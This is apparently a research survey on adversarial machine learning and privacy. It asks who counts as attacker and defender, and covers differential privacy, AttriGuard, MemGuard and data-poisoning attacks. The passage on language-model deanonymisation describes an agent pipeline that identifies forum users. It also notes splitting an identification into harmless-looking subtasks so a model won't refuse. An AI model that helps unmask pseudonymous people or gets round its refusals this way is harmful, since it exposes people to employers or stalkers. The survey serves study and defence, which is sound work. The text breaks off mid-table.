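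The study covers one conference in one year and does not report how often the coders agreed before they discussed a paper. The coders also had a stake in the answer, since two had co-written an earlier paper defending some attacks and a third had helped to propose protective optimization technologies, which let people outside a system influence how it treats them. The study also excluded membership inference, one of the attacks with the clearest use for affected people.

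Their observation that research on beneficial attacks came almost exclusively from outside the core field is now out of date. Zhang and colleagues list protective methods published at ICML and ICLR, two other leading machine-learning conferences.

### Can a defence do harm?

The earlier paper, *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020), points out that facial recognition is usually controlled by those who already have power, such as employers, landlords and the police, while the people it is used on often can't opt out. It cites Clearview AI, which collected faces from the public web and required anyone opting out to send an image of their government identification. For people in this position, an attack may be the only way to resist a system or find out what it does. But a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank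 robber, so a defence against one also works against the other.

They give three examples of useful attacks. Membership inference could show someone that their picture is in a facial recognition database and help them decide whether they can sue. Adversarial examples could let photographers publish pictures of a protest without exposing the people in them. Attacks that recover a lender's model may be one of the few ways to learn whether race or gender affects the lender's decisions. Hardening the models against these attacks would prevent all three uses.

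Albert, Penney and colleagues also argue that an arms race can make surveillance more invasive. In their scenario, a state uses facial recognition against a peaceful protest, and dissidents cover their faces. The state adopts methods that recognise partly covered faces, so the dissidents switch to clothing with adversarial patterns. The state then hardens its models against the clothing, and the dissidents try 3D-printed glasses. Finally, the state identifies people by their irises or the way they walk instead of by their faces.

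This scenario is the weaker part of the case. The dissidents' attacks drive the escalation as much as the state's defences do, and a state might adopt gait recognition anyway because it works on people whose faces a camera can't see. The simpler point, that hardening a system takes an option away from the people subject to it, doesn't depend on any forecast.

The main argument on the other side is that no technique for improving robustness applies only to applications with a positive impact, as Yang and colleagues wrote. Theirs was one of the teams whose impact statements Albert, Delano and colleagues coded. A training method that keeps a hospital's scan reader accurate on altered images can do the same for a surveillance system. If researchers can't choose who uses their methods, they have to judge the overall effect, and there is plenty of ordinary fraud to prevent. Vassilev and colleagues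 report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020.

Published attacks can also serve either side. A disguise that hides a protester can help a fraudster, and research meant to warn people who rely on a protection can help others defeat it. For example, LightShed, a tool that University of Cambridge researchers helped develop, detects and removes the perturbations that artists add to their work.

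People affected by a model can have conflicting interests in whether it resists membership inference. Resistance protects patients whose presence in a study would reveal a diagnosis, but it also stops a photographer from finding out whether a company trained on her pictures. Whose interest should come first depends on the model and its data, so a rule that always favours attackers or always favours defenders will sometimes be wrong.

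The argument from general-purpose methods is convincing for researchers who publish openly but much less so for vendors, who know their clients. The 2020 paper's recommendations are mostly for vendors and include refusing to harden systems for clients where human rights are at risk, and building tools that log attacks or disable themselves when misused. Albert, Penney and colleagues admit that such voluntary measures have had limited success against abuses of commercial spyware. A log of attacks on a police system could also help the police find the people who tried to avoid it.

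The argument also does not show that robustness is good in itself. Albert, Delano and colleagues count Yang's paper among those that reject that view. They add that a general technique can still favour some users over others, because faster processing of large datasets mostly benefits those who have the data.

### How official texts assign the roles

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines attacks by what the operator wants. An integrity violation occurs when someone forces an AI system to "misperform against its intended objectives". If the police intend a system to identify demonstrators, a demonstrator who deliberately defeats it has violated its integrity. Misuse enablement means getting around technical restrictions the system's owner imposed.

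"Privacy compromise" covers unauthorised access to a model's weights and design as well as to its training data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that traditional cybersecurity would call this confidentiality, but that adversarial machine learning has tended to use "privacy" for both. A rejected applicant who copies a lender's model to look for racial bias therefore commits a privacy compromise against the lender.

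"Attacker" and "defender" are technical labels, and they don't settle who is in the right. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance without legal force, and it doesn't recommend how much risk to accept. It also covers some legitimate attackers under red teaming, which is structured testing, often with adversarial methods, for flaws in a system, including undesirable behaviour. The definition doesn't mention the operator's consent, so it could cover a journalist who systematically probes a hiring model. It doesn't cover someone who only wants to avoid being recognised, because that person isn't testing anything.

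Article 15 of the EU AI Act identifies attackers by their lack of permission. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities and change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. High-risk systems include those that decide university admissions or evaluate creditworthiness and some used in law enforcement, so the duty to resist attack covers many of the systems that people have most reason to contest.

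Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act treats accidents and deliberate acts separately. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the standard for attacks is slightly lower because providers have less control over what outsiders do.

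At one point they call the outsiders "malicious", where the Article's word is "unauthorised". The difference matters for anyone who attacks a system for a good reason. A student who probes an admissions model for bias is unauthorised but not malicious, and the official wording has no exception for good motives. A provider can authorise an auditor, but that lets the provider choose who investigates it.

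The Act requires security measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and Nolte and colleagues read the relevant risks as those to health, safety and fundamental rights. One could argue from this that a provider need not harden a system against people who are protecting their own fundamental rights. That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from the text, and a provider has little commercial reason to argue for it. However, Article 15 places duties on the provider and does not forbid anyone to alter their own data. Other laws determine the legal position of the technical attacker.

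### The legal position of people who alter their own data

Creators have turned to technical protection partly because the law is uncertain. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) describes creators who change their terms of service, block web crawlers, put up paywalls, take work down or use tools meant to poison models. Using poisoning tools may itself raise legal questions.

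Stuff's *In the Face of Rampant AI* (2026), an article on data poisoning as civil disobedience, says it is unclear whether poisoning by individual users is legal. Users may face criminal penalties under US or UK laws on computer fraud and misuse, and interfering with a model would probably breach the AI company's terms of service. The article adds that even unlawful poisoning might be ethically justified if practices the law allows cause serious injustice.

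Both legal risks depend on how the altered data reach the model. Terms of service are a contract, so they are a weaker basis for a claim against an artist who has never opened an account with the company. An artist who posts altered pictures on her own site also doesn't enter anyone's computer, because the company's crawler collects them from her site. Someone who uploads corrupted records directly into a company's system faces more legal risk.

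Intent may also affect who counts as the attacker. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners links to an endless supply of faulty code for AI crawlers to collect. The project's organisers say on their website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An artist whose perturbation only stops a model from imitating her style can state a much narrower aim.

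Legal advice to companies can overlook this distinction. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, a guide by the British law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, treats poisoning as a threat to organisations that build or buy models. It recommends supplier checks, contractual warranties of data integrity, and audit rights. Under this approach, a photographer who alters her own pictures would count only as a source of contamination.

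US copyright law's rule against breaking digital locks might bar an operator from removing the perturbation. *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (Authors Alliance, 2025) explains that the rule forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a protected work. A measure qualifies only if it ordinarily requires some information, process or treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access.

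A protective perturbation seems a poor fit for the access rule, because it is designed to let everyone see the picture. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* cites a 2017 ruling by a federal court in California, *Hattler v. Ashton*, that the rule excludes technologies that permit access to a work but restrict copying. Parties to current disputes over YouTube downloads disagree about whether YouTube's measures control access or only restrict copying. A perturbation makes a copy less useful for training but doesn't even prevent copying. Under the *Hattler* reading, an operator that strips it out would probably not break the access rule, although copying the picture could still infringe copyright.

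People who probe models face a similar uncertainty. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar) examines how the main US anti-hacking law applies to prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. The paper cites 23 AI experts who called in 2024 for legal and technical protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

Such probing can be the only source of evidence. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports a British survey in which 22% of artists said AI developers had trained on their work, while 63% were unsure. UK law doesn't require developers to publish which copyright works they used. In a case against OpenAI, a court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters counted as reproductions. The proof of memorisation came from prompting the deployed system, because the developer had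 no duty to disclose it. In the NIST taxonomy, extracting training data in this way is a privacy attack.

### Roles in nine cases

Who moves first depends on the roles. People who probe or evade a finished model move second, while those who alter their data before release move first.

| Case | Technical attacker | Technical defender | Who is harmed | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise used for benefit fraud | Fraudster | Identity-checking service | The public fund that pays out | Service |
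| Altered photos of a protest | Photographer | Police | Demonstrators, if the police identify them | Photographer |
| Noise added to page likes | User's browser extension | Data broker | User, if the broker infers a private fact | Extension |
| Perturbed artwork | Artist | Developer of an image generator | Artist, if the model imitates the work | Artist |
| Poison Fountain | Website owners | Developers of language models | Developers, and people who rely on faulty code | Website owners |
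| Copying a credit model to check for bias | Applicant or researcher | Lender | Applicants, if the model discriminates; the lender, if its secrets leak | Lender |
| Prompting a model for song lyrics | Rights holder | Model's developer | Songwriters, if the model reproduces their work | Developer |
| Membership inference on a medical model | Outsider with query access | Hospital | Patients whose diagnosis it reveals | Hospital |
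| Savings borrowed for a loan application | Applicant | Lender | Lender, if the applicant defaults | Lender |

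## What may the adversary know and do when the goal is privacy?

A privacy attack succeeds when someone learns something true, so unlike an evasion attack, it doesn't require the model to make a mistake. An outsider can find out that a patient's record was in a hospital's training data even if the hospital's model works perfectly. A data broker that infers political views from page likes wants its own classifier to be right, while the user needs it to be wrong to keep those views private.

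"Snooper" here means either the outsider or the broker. A threat model for privacy specifies what the snooper already knows, what they can see and how they may analyse it. The table lists three common choices, from the strongest snooper to the weakest.

| Protection | What the snooper may know and do | What the protection guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Knows every record but one, and may use any method, now or later | A limit on what the result reveals about any one record |
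| Filter trained against an opponent | Knows the filter, and may use any classifier of a chosen type | A low average success rate for those classifiers, if training really found the best one |
| Evasion of the snooper's classifier | Uses an unknown classifier that resembles the protector's own | A limit on how much the data change, but none on what the snooper infers |

### Differential privacy

In symbols, the definition given earlier requires of a randomised computation $M$ that, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ (which differ in only one person's record) and any set $S$ of possible results,

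$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

A looser version adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side.

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a rare disease. One record can change the count by at most 1, so the hospital can satisfy the definition by adding random noise from the Laplace distribution with an average size of $1/\epsilon$. The published figure is then off by an average of 1 at $\epsilon=1$ and 10 at $\epsilon=0.1$. An error of 10 hardly matters for a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 12 useless. Hamm (2016) explains in *Minimax Filter* that, in general, the noise must grow in proportion to the largest change that one record can make to the result.

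The definition is equivalent to a limit on a statistical test. The snooper sees the result and has to decide whether it came from the dataset with Alice's record or the one without it. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the chance of deciding that Alice is present when she is absent, and let $b$ be the chance of missing her when she is present. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) states the limit as

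$$a+e^{\epsilon}b\ge 1-\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{\epsilon}a+b\ge 1-\delta.$$

If $\delta=0$ and the snooper accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the second inequality caps the true-positive rate, $1-b$, at $e^{\epsilon}\times 1\%$, or about 2.7% at $\epsilon=1$. A snooper who ignored the result and picked 1% of people at random would catch 1% of those present, so the result adds little. At $\epsilon=8$ that cap is far above 100%, so only the first inequality matters. It requires a miss rate of at least $0.99/e^{8}$, about 0.03%, so the true-positive rate can reach about 99.97%.

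| $\epsilon$ | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest accuracy if Alice is equally likely to be present or absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These figures are ceilings, and a particular system may leak much less. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the test to the 2020 US census, makes this point about computations that satisfy the same $\epsilon$. A guarantee can be more exact if it gives the whole curve of achievable error rates. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) requires that telling two neighbouring datasets apart be at least as hard as telling two given distributions apart from a single draw. If those distributions are bell curves one standard deviation apart, an adversary with a 1% false positive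 rate correctly identifies at most 9.2% of the people in the dataset. Researchers can also run attacks to estimate a lower bound on the real leak.

### What the guarantee withstands and what it leaves open

The differential privacy guarantee holds even if the adversary knows every record in the dataset except one. It doesn't depend on which classifier the adversary uses or how much computing power they have, and processing the result afterwards can't weaken it. How confident the adversary can become still depends on what they believed beforehand. After seeing a result with $\epsilon=1$, someone who thought there was a 1% chance that Alice was in the data can be at most about 2.7% sure, but someone who was already 90% sure can reach 96%.

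Differential privacy does not prevent inferences about a person that would be possible without their record. Suppose a study finds that people who rate a certain set of apps usually live in Chicago. Anyone who sees Alice's public ratings can now guess her city, whether or not she took part in the study. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes the guarantee as a bound on the additional risk of a secret being revealed. Alice's participation added almost no risk, but that may not reassure someone worried about what a data broker believes about them.

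Related records also weaken the protection. If the data include five relatives who carry the same gene, removing all five can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to $e^{5\epsilon}$, which is about 148 at $\epsilon=1$.

People who don't trust the organisation collecting their data can add noise to it themselves before sending it. This is local differential privacy, and it requires that any two possible records produce any given noisy record with nearly the same probability. It limits what an adversary can infer about the person, but it makes the data much less useful because the noise must hide everything about the record. In Hamm's experiments on faces, speech and movement, noise alone stopped a classifier from inferring the private attribute only when there was so much of it that the data were no longer useful.

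### Training a filter against an opponent

Often someone wants to hide a particular fact and keep the rest. A person might share motion data from a phone with a fitness service, which needs to recognise walking and sitting but not to identify the person. Hamm's minimax filter does this by training against an opponent. A filter $T_u$ with parameters $u$ transforms the data $x$ before release. An opponent $h_v$ tries to predict the private attribute $s$ from the filtered data, and an honest analyst $k_w$ tries to predict something useful, $t$. The filter solves

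$$\max_u\Big[\min_v\,\mathbb{E}\,l\big(h_v(T_u(x)),s\big)\;-\;\rho\,\min_w\,\mathbb{E}\,l\big(k_w(T_u(x)),t\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over people and $l$ is the loss. The first inner minimum is the loss of the best opponent in the chosen class, which the filter tries to make as large as possible. The second is the loss of the best analyst. Without that term, the filter could achieve perfect privacy by releasing nothing but zeros. The number $\rho$ sets how much usefulness counts relative to privacy. Training alternates between finding a good opponent and analyst for the current filter and adjusting the filter in response.

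A privacy filter involves nearly the same game as robust training, but Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, point out that the parties move in the opposite order. The person perturbing the data moves first, and the classifier's owner responds by trying to classify the perturbed data correctly. Similar algorithms can solve both problems.

Hamm tested the filter on three datasets. Before filtering, a classifier identified which of 15 people was carrying a phone with 70% accuracy from its motion data, and which of 43 people was speaking with 62% accuracy from simple statistics of their voice. It recognised gender from a face with 90% accuracy. The best minimax filters brought all three accuracies close to chance (7%, 2% and 50%), with little loss of accuracy in recognising activities, happy speech and smiles.

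The adversary in every test was logistic regression, which draws a linear boundary, so these results don't show that a more flexible classifier would have failed. Hamm also warns that the filter protects only the attribute it was trained to hide. If people later consider another attribute sensitive, data they have already released may expose it.

### Why a later classifier can recover the attribute

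The formula uses the best opponent in a class, but training only approximates that opponent. The opponent learns while the filter keeps changing, so it may do badly because it hasn't adapted to the current filter, even when the information is still in the data. A snooper who gets the finished data faces a filter that no longer changes and can take as long as necessary.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed this with Twitter messages. They trained a neural network to turn each message into a list of numbers, from which one classifier predicted either the message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They trained a second classifier, the opponent, to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same numbers, and trained the network to make it fail. The opponent's accuracy fell to around 50%, which is chance. They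 then froze the network and trained a new classifier on its output, using the opponent's design and data.

| Task and private attribute | Later classifier, no opponent in training | Later classifier, after training against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Training against an opponent removed some information about race but very little about gender or age. On new messages, the classifier did even better at predicting race in the sentiment task, at 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger opponents, several opponents at once and heavier penalties. Each helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely. The race labels were guesses based on dialect and location, so the experiment partly measures how well a classifier recognises a dialect. This doesn't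 affect the comparison between the two classifiers, which had the same labels.

A snooper may also use a type of classifier that the filter was not trained against. Suppose a filter trained against logistic regression releases one number per person, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability in group A and always 0 in group B. The average is 0 in both groups, so logistic regression gives the number no weight and cannot distinguish the groups. A classifier that squares the number identifies everyone's group correctly.

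Methods that remove an attribute from a model's internal representation often have this gap. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that data are safe from linear classifiers exactly when the group averages are equal, but that averages that are equal in the data used to fit the method may differ in new data. Training against nonlinear opponents helps, but according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), it often leaves some of the attribute behind and can be unstable. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) instead try to remove all statistical dependence between the data and the attribute, so that the data would not help any classifier predict the attribute.

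Robust classifiers have the same weakness when an attacker changes methods. Hamm and Mehra trained a classifier of handwritten digits against gradient-based attacks. When attacks could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, the classifier's error rate was at most 8.5% under gradient-based attacks but 95.6% under attacks from a neural network trained to generate perturbations.

Even a perfect method can't hide an attribute that is tied to the useful prediction. In the invented lender's data from earlier, 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, but only 20 of 100 in group B. If the filtered data let the lender predict repayment perfectly, a snooper can guess "group A" for everyone who would repay and "group B" for everyone else, and be right for 130 of the 200 applicants, or 65%. Lowering this to 50% requires making the repayment predictions worse.

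### Evading the snooper's classifier

A user who can't rely on a differentially private service or a trained filter can try to mislead the kind of classifier a snooper is likely to use. Jia and Gong (2018) tested this on people who rated apps on Google Play. The snooper wants to know which of 25 cities each user lives in, and trains a classifier on the ratings of users who publicly list their city. Jia and Gong's software, AttriGuard, changes some ratings on the user's behalf without knowing the user's city or the snooper's classifier.

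AttriGuard trains its own classifier on users who list their city. For each of the 25 cities, it looks for the smallest set of changes to the user's ratings that makes this classifier choose that city. This is a targeted evasion attack, except that the user can decide whether the software may change existing ratings, add new ones or both. If the changes transfer, they also mislead the snooper's classifier.

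Finally, AttriGuard picks one of the 25 sets of changes at random. Always steering towards the same city would need too many changes for some users. The ideal probabilities $p_i$ might be equal for all cities or match each city's share of users, so that the snooper does no better than someone who hasn't seen the ratings. A limit $\beta$ on the average number of changes pulls the probabilities away from this ideal. If $n_i$ is the number of changes needed for city $i$, the best probability is

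$$M_i=\frac{p_i}{\mu n_i+\lambda},$$

where $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are constants that make the probabilities add up to 1 and the average number of changes equal to $\beta$.

Suppose there are three cities and a user's ratings already point to the first, so $n=(0,2,6)$. Picking each city a third of the time would take 2.67 changes on average. With a limit of 2 changes on average, the constants are $\lambda=3/4$ and $\mu=1/8$, and the probabilities become 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. AttriGuard then leaves this user's ratings unchanged 44% of the time, and in those cases the snooper's guess is probably right. The protection holds on average over many users but is not guaranteed for any particular user.

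The dataset had 16,238 users, who had each rated an average of 23 out of 10,000 apps. Without protection, the snooper's classifiers found the right city for about 40% of users, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city. When AttriGuard changed at most 4 ratings per user on average, the accuracy of several attacks fell by 75%, to about 10%. Accuracy was still below 15% when AttriGuard and the snooper learned from entirely different users. Four ratings is about a sixth of what a typical user had rated. Jia and Gong counted changed ratings but did not measure whether users' app recommendations got worse.

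They also tested snoopers who knew about AttriGuard. One trained on ratings that AttriGuard had altered, and did almost exactly as well as a snooper who hadn't. Another tried to remove AttriGuard's changes by looking for broad patterns across all users' ratings. This attack was only 27% accurate to begin with, but it lost accuracy most slowly as AttriGuard made more changes. These tests cover a few attacks from 2018, and no theorem limits how well a better attack could do against AttriGuard. In a later chapter, Jia and Gong predict an arms race in which snoopers adopt more robust classifiers and users need larger changes to mislead them. Protective changes to face photos have run into the same problem.

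### MemGuard and the attacks that ignore its noise

An operator can use the same method to protect its training data. Many classifiers return a confidence score for every possible label, and they tend to be more confident about records they trained on. A snooper can train a second classifier to recognise this pattern and infer whether a record was in the training data. MemGuard (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to the scores to mislead this second classifier.

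The operator trains its own membership classifier and, for each query, looks for the smallest noise that brings the classifier's estimated probability of membership to exactly 50%. The noisy scores must still add up to 1, and the highest score must still belong to the same label, because even a 1% change in predicted labels might be unacceptable in medicine or finance. MemGuard adds the noise with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget. If the smallest suitable noise has a total size of 0.8 and the budget is 0.4, MemGuard adds the noise half the time. It always gives the same answer to the same query, because otherwise an attacker could repeat the query and work out which answer was the true one.

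Without MemGuard, the strongest attack guessed membership correctly 81% of the time on a dataset of places that people visited. When MemGuard added enough noise, every attack that Jia and colleagues tested was right 50% of the time, including two designed to account for MemGuard.

But the predicted labels still revealed membership. The model in that test was right for 100% of its training records and only 60.3% of other records. An adversary who knows a record's correct label can guess "member" when the model gets it right and "non-member" when it doesn't. On an equal mix of members and non-members, this is correct for $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-0.603)$, or about 70%, of records. MemGuard can't affect this attack because it never changes the predicted label.

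In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) made fuller use of the labels by altering a record at random many times and counting how often the model still gave the correct label. The label tends to stay correct under more alteration if the model trained on the record, because training records lie further from the decision boundary. Li and Zhang (2020) found the same independently in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary gives exactly the same information as the confidence score, so hiding the score withholds no information from an adversary who can measure the distance.

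| Dataset | Attack on scores, no defence | Attack on scores, with MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchases | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard's threat model assumed that the adversary would see the model's confidence scores and use them. The two adaptive attacks also used the scores, so they couldn't reveal the weakness of this assumption. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest comparing an attack on a defended model's scores with simply guessing membership from whether the predicted label is correct. If the attack does much worse, the defence is probably hiding the signal without removing it.

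Label-only attacks need many queries, and those in the table used 10,000 per record. On photographs, about 2,500 queries matched an attack that used the model's scores, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues put the cost at roughly $0.25 per record. An operator could limit queries, but a snooper could open more accounts. A more serious limitation, reported in *OSLO* (2024), is that earlier label-only attacks struggled to find many members when they had to keep false positives low. An attack that is right 80% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members may not be able to establish with confidence that any particular patient was in the data. The models in these tests had also trained on small datasets and fitted them very closely, which makes membership inference easier.

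Among the defences that Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared, only differentially private training and a strong penalty on large parameters consistently reduced the leak. Both made the models less accurate. Differentially private training matched the accuracy of an undefended model only with an $\epsilon$ above 100, at which the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. The best compromise was to take a model trained on public data and then train it on the private data with differential privacy.

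### Language models as snoopers

The attacker in AttriGuard needs a table of ratings and thousands of users who reveal the attribute, but a language model can work directly from what someone has written. AutoProfiler, a 2025 system by Du and colleagues, uses four language-model agents to extract personal attributes from pseudonymous posts, with a reported accuracy of 85–92%. Its designers still searched LinkedIn by hand to link those attributes to a real identity.

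Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated that step as well. They collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, summarised each user's posts, and had a language model remove names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It named the right person for 226 users (67%), the wrong person for 25, and no one for the rest.

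The same agent tried to identify 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published with some details removed. Lermen and colleagues judged that it identified 9 of them correctly and 2 wrongly, though nobody could confirm the matches. Li had earlier identified 6 people from 24 of the transcripts by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks that a model wouldn't refuse, a trick the newer agent didn't need.

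To measure performance at scale, Lermen and colleagues also built a pipeline without web search. A language model extracts identifying details from each user's posts, a numerical search finds the most similar profiles in a database, and stronger models compare the best candidates and rate the confidence of the match. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the pipeline found the right account for 45.1% of people at a confidence threshold where 99% of its answers were correct. The numerical search alone found 4.4%. A method that compares lists of attributes such as employers and cities, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

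People who write more are easier to match. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, the pipeline matched only 3.1% of those who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more (at 90% precision, so 90% of its answers were correct).

In real searches, most pseudonymous accounts may have no match in the snooper's database, and every wrong match makes the correct ones less trustworthy. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the pipeline would still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. The test was too small to establish this, because it included only 5,000 accounts with no match, and to reach that precision the pipeline could wrongly match only about one in a million such accounts. If it wrongly matched one in 10,000 of them, about 8% of its answers would be correct.

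The 67% is probably higher than the rate for people who are trying to stay anonymous. Someone who links their forum account to LinkedIn isn't hiding, and may have revealed more in their posts. But newer models have since overtaken the ones in these experiments, such as GPT-5.2. However, Nyffenegger and colleagues, whose work Lermen and colleagues cite, found that even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

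The clearest change is how little time and money identification now takes. A skilled investigator could already have found many of these people, but it might have taken hours for each one. The agent took minutes and cost between $1 and $4 per profile, or about $1.50 to $6 for each correct identification. At that price, trying 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. Most people who post under a pseudonym have relied on nobody being willing to spend hours identifying them. A realistic threat model now has to include an employer checking a list of job applicants, or a stalker who can spend only a few dollars to identify one person.

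Operators can make this harder by limiting bulk access to posts. Model developers could train models to refuse such requests, but each step in the pipeline (summarising, searching and ranking) is an ordinary task on its own.

### Rewriting text with a model as the opponent

Writers can use the same models to protect their privacy. In adversarial anonymisation, one language model reads a text, guesses the author's attributes and points to the clues it used. A second model rewrites those passages, and the first guesses again. Suppose someone writes that the tram was late, so they missed the start of their shift on the ward, but the lake is warm enough for a swim. The first model might guess a nurse in Zurich. The second could change the text to mention only a late journey to work and good weather, leaving far fewer clues. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Staab and colleagues showing that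 language models can anonymise text while keeping it useful.

This improves on deleting names and addresses, which leaves clues such as the tram and the lake. But it relies on a trained opponent without the formula, and it has the same weakness. The rewriting removes only the clues that today's model detects, while the post may stay online for years. Lermen and colleagues cite two studies in which contextual details still revealed sensitive attributes after explicit identifiers were removed, and they expect some clues to survive even a model's rewriting. Checking each post separately also misses clues that build up over time, as the film discussions show, so a writer would need to give the opponent everything they have already posted under the same name.

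Lermen and colleagues argue that differential privacy and k-anonymity, which makes each record share its identifying details with at least $k-1$ others, were designed for structured databases and don't account for attacks like theirs. They are right about k-anonymity, but differential privacy limits every method of attack, including those that use a language model. It is hard to apply, though, to a post that other people are supposed to read. Under local differential privacy with a small $\epsilon$, any two possible posts would have to produce the same published text with nearly equal probability, so the published text would convey almost nothing the writer meant to say.

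## Who is the adversary when the goal is fairness?

In a privacy threat model, the adversary is obviously someone trying to learn private information. Fairness measures only compare a model's decisions across groups, so they don't specify an adversary. Fairness researchers still often write about adversaries, and they use the word in three different senses.

| Adversary | What it is | What it does |
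|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | A person outside the operator's control | Alters training data so that the model discriminates |
| Opponent | A second model that the operator trains alongside the first | Tries to guess people's group from the first model's output |
| Chooser | A step in the training calculation | Picks the group or weighting on which the model does worst |

The operator wants the poisoner to fail but wants the opponent and the chooser to be as capable as possible, because a weak one misses the model's discrimination. Success against one adversary is also little evidence of success against the others. For example, a model that fooled its opponent throughout training may still have learned from poisoned records.

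### Poisoning data to make a model discriminate

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests that an attacker who poisons training data might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or to profit from biased decisions, for example on loans. The first aim can succeed only if somebody notices the bias, while the second works best if it goes undetected.

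The anchoring attack needs no mathematics beyond a measure of distance. Against the invented lender, the poisoner would pick someone in group A labelled "defaulted" and add near-copies labelled "repaid", then pick someone in group B labelled "repaid" and add near-copies labelled "defaulted". A model trained on the poisoned data tends to approve more people like the first and fewer like the second. The poisoner can pick these targets at random or pick people with many similar neighbours, so that each copy affects more decisions.

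The influence attack instead searches for the most damaging records. It maximises

$$L_{adv}=\ell_{acc}+\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,d_\theta(x_i),$$

where $\ell_{acc}$ is the model's ordinary loss, $z_i$ is person $i$'s group, $\bar z$ is the average of $z_i$, and $d_\theta(x_i)$ is the person's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the favourable side. The sum is large when one group lies mostly on the favourable side and the other mostly on the unfavourable side. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the poisoner cares about unfairness relative to plain error.

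The attack starts with one favourable record from the advantaged group and one unfavourable record from the disadvantaged group, and copies them until the poisoner's budget runs out. It then alternates between retraining the model and moving the two records in the direction that increases $L_{adv}$. After each move, it shifts each one back to the nearest point that an anomaly detector would accept, so filtering out unusual records doesn't remove them.

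Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on German credit records, the COMPAS data on reoffending and a survey of drug use, with gender as the group. The influence attack damaged fairness the most. An older attack aimed only at accuracy damaged accuracy a lot but fairness much less. Mehrabi and colleagues presented these results as charts, but Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, reran the anchoring attacks and published numerical results alongside those for their own attack.

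Chan and Tong's attack pushes a model toward the most unfair classifier possible, which approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The attack trains a surrogate model, finds people whose predictions don't yet fit this pattern, adds copies of them to the training data with labels that fit it, and repeats. It needs only the surrogate's predictions, not its gradients, so it also works on models such as decision trees. Chan and Tong prove that with unlimited poisoned data, a strategy of this kind forces naive Bayes, a simple type of model, to decide by group alone.

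The table gives changes in percentage points with equal numbers of poisoned and clean records. The gap is the difference between the groups in either the rate of correct favourable decisions or the rate of mistaken favourable decisions, whichever difference is larger. The random anchoring figures are for the version that selects the most unfair of its candidate datasets.

| Data and model | Random anchoring: accuracy | Random anchoring: gap | Chan and Tong: accuracy | Chan and Tong: gap |
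|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | −6.5 | +37.0 | −23.5 | +82.8 |
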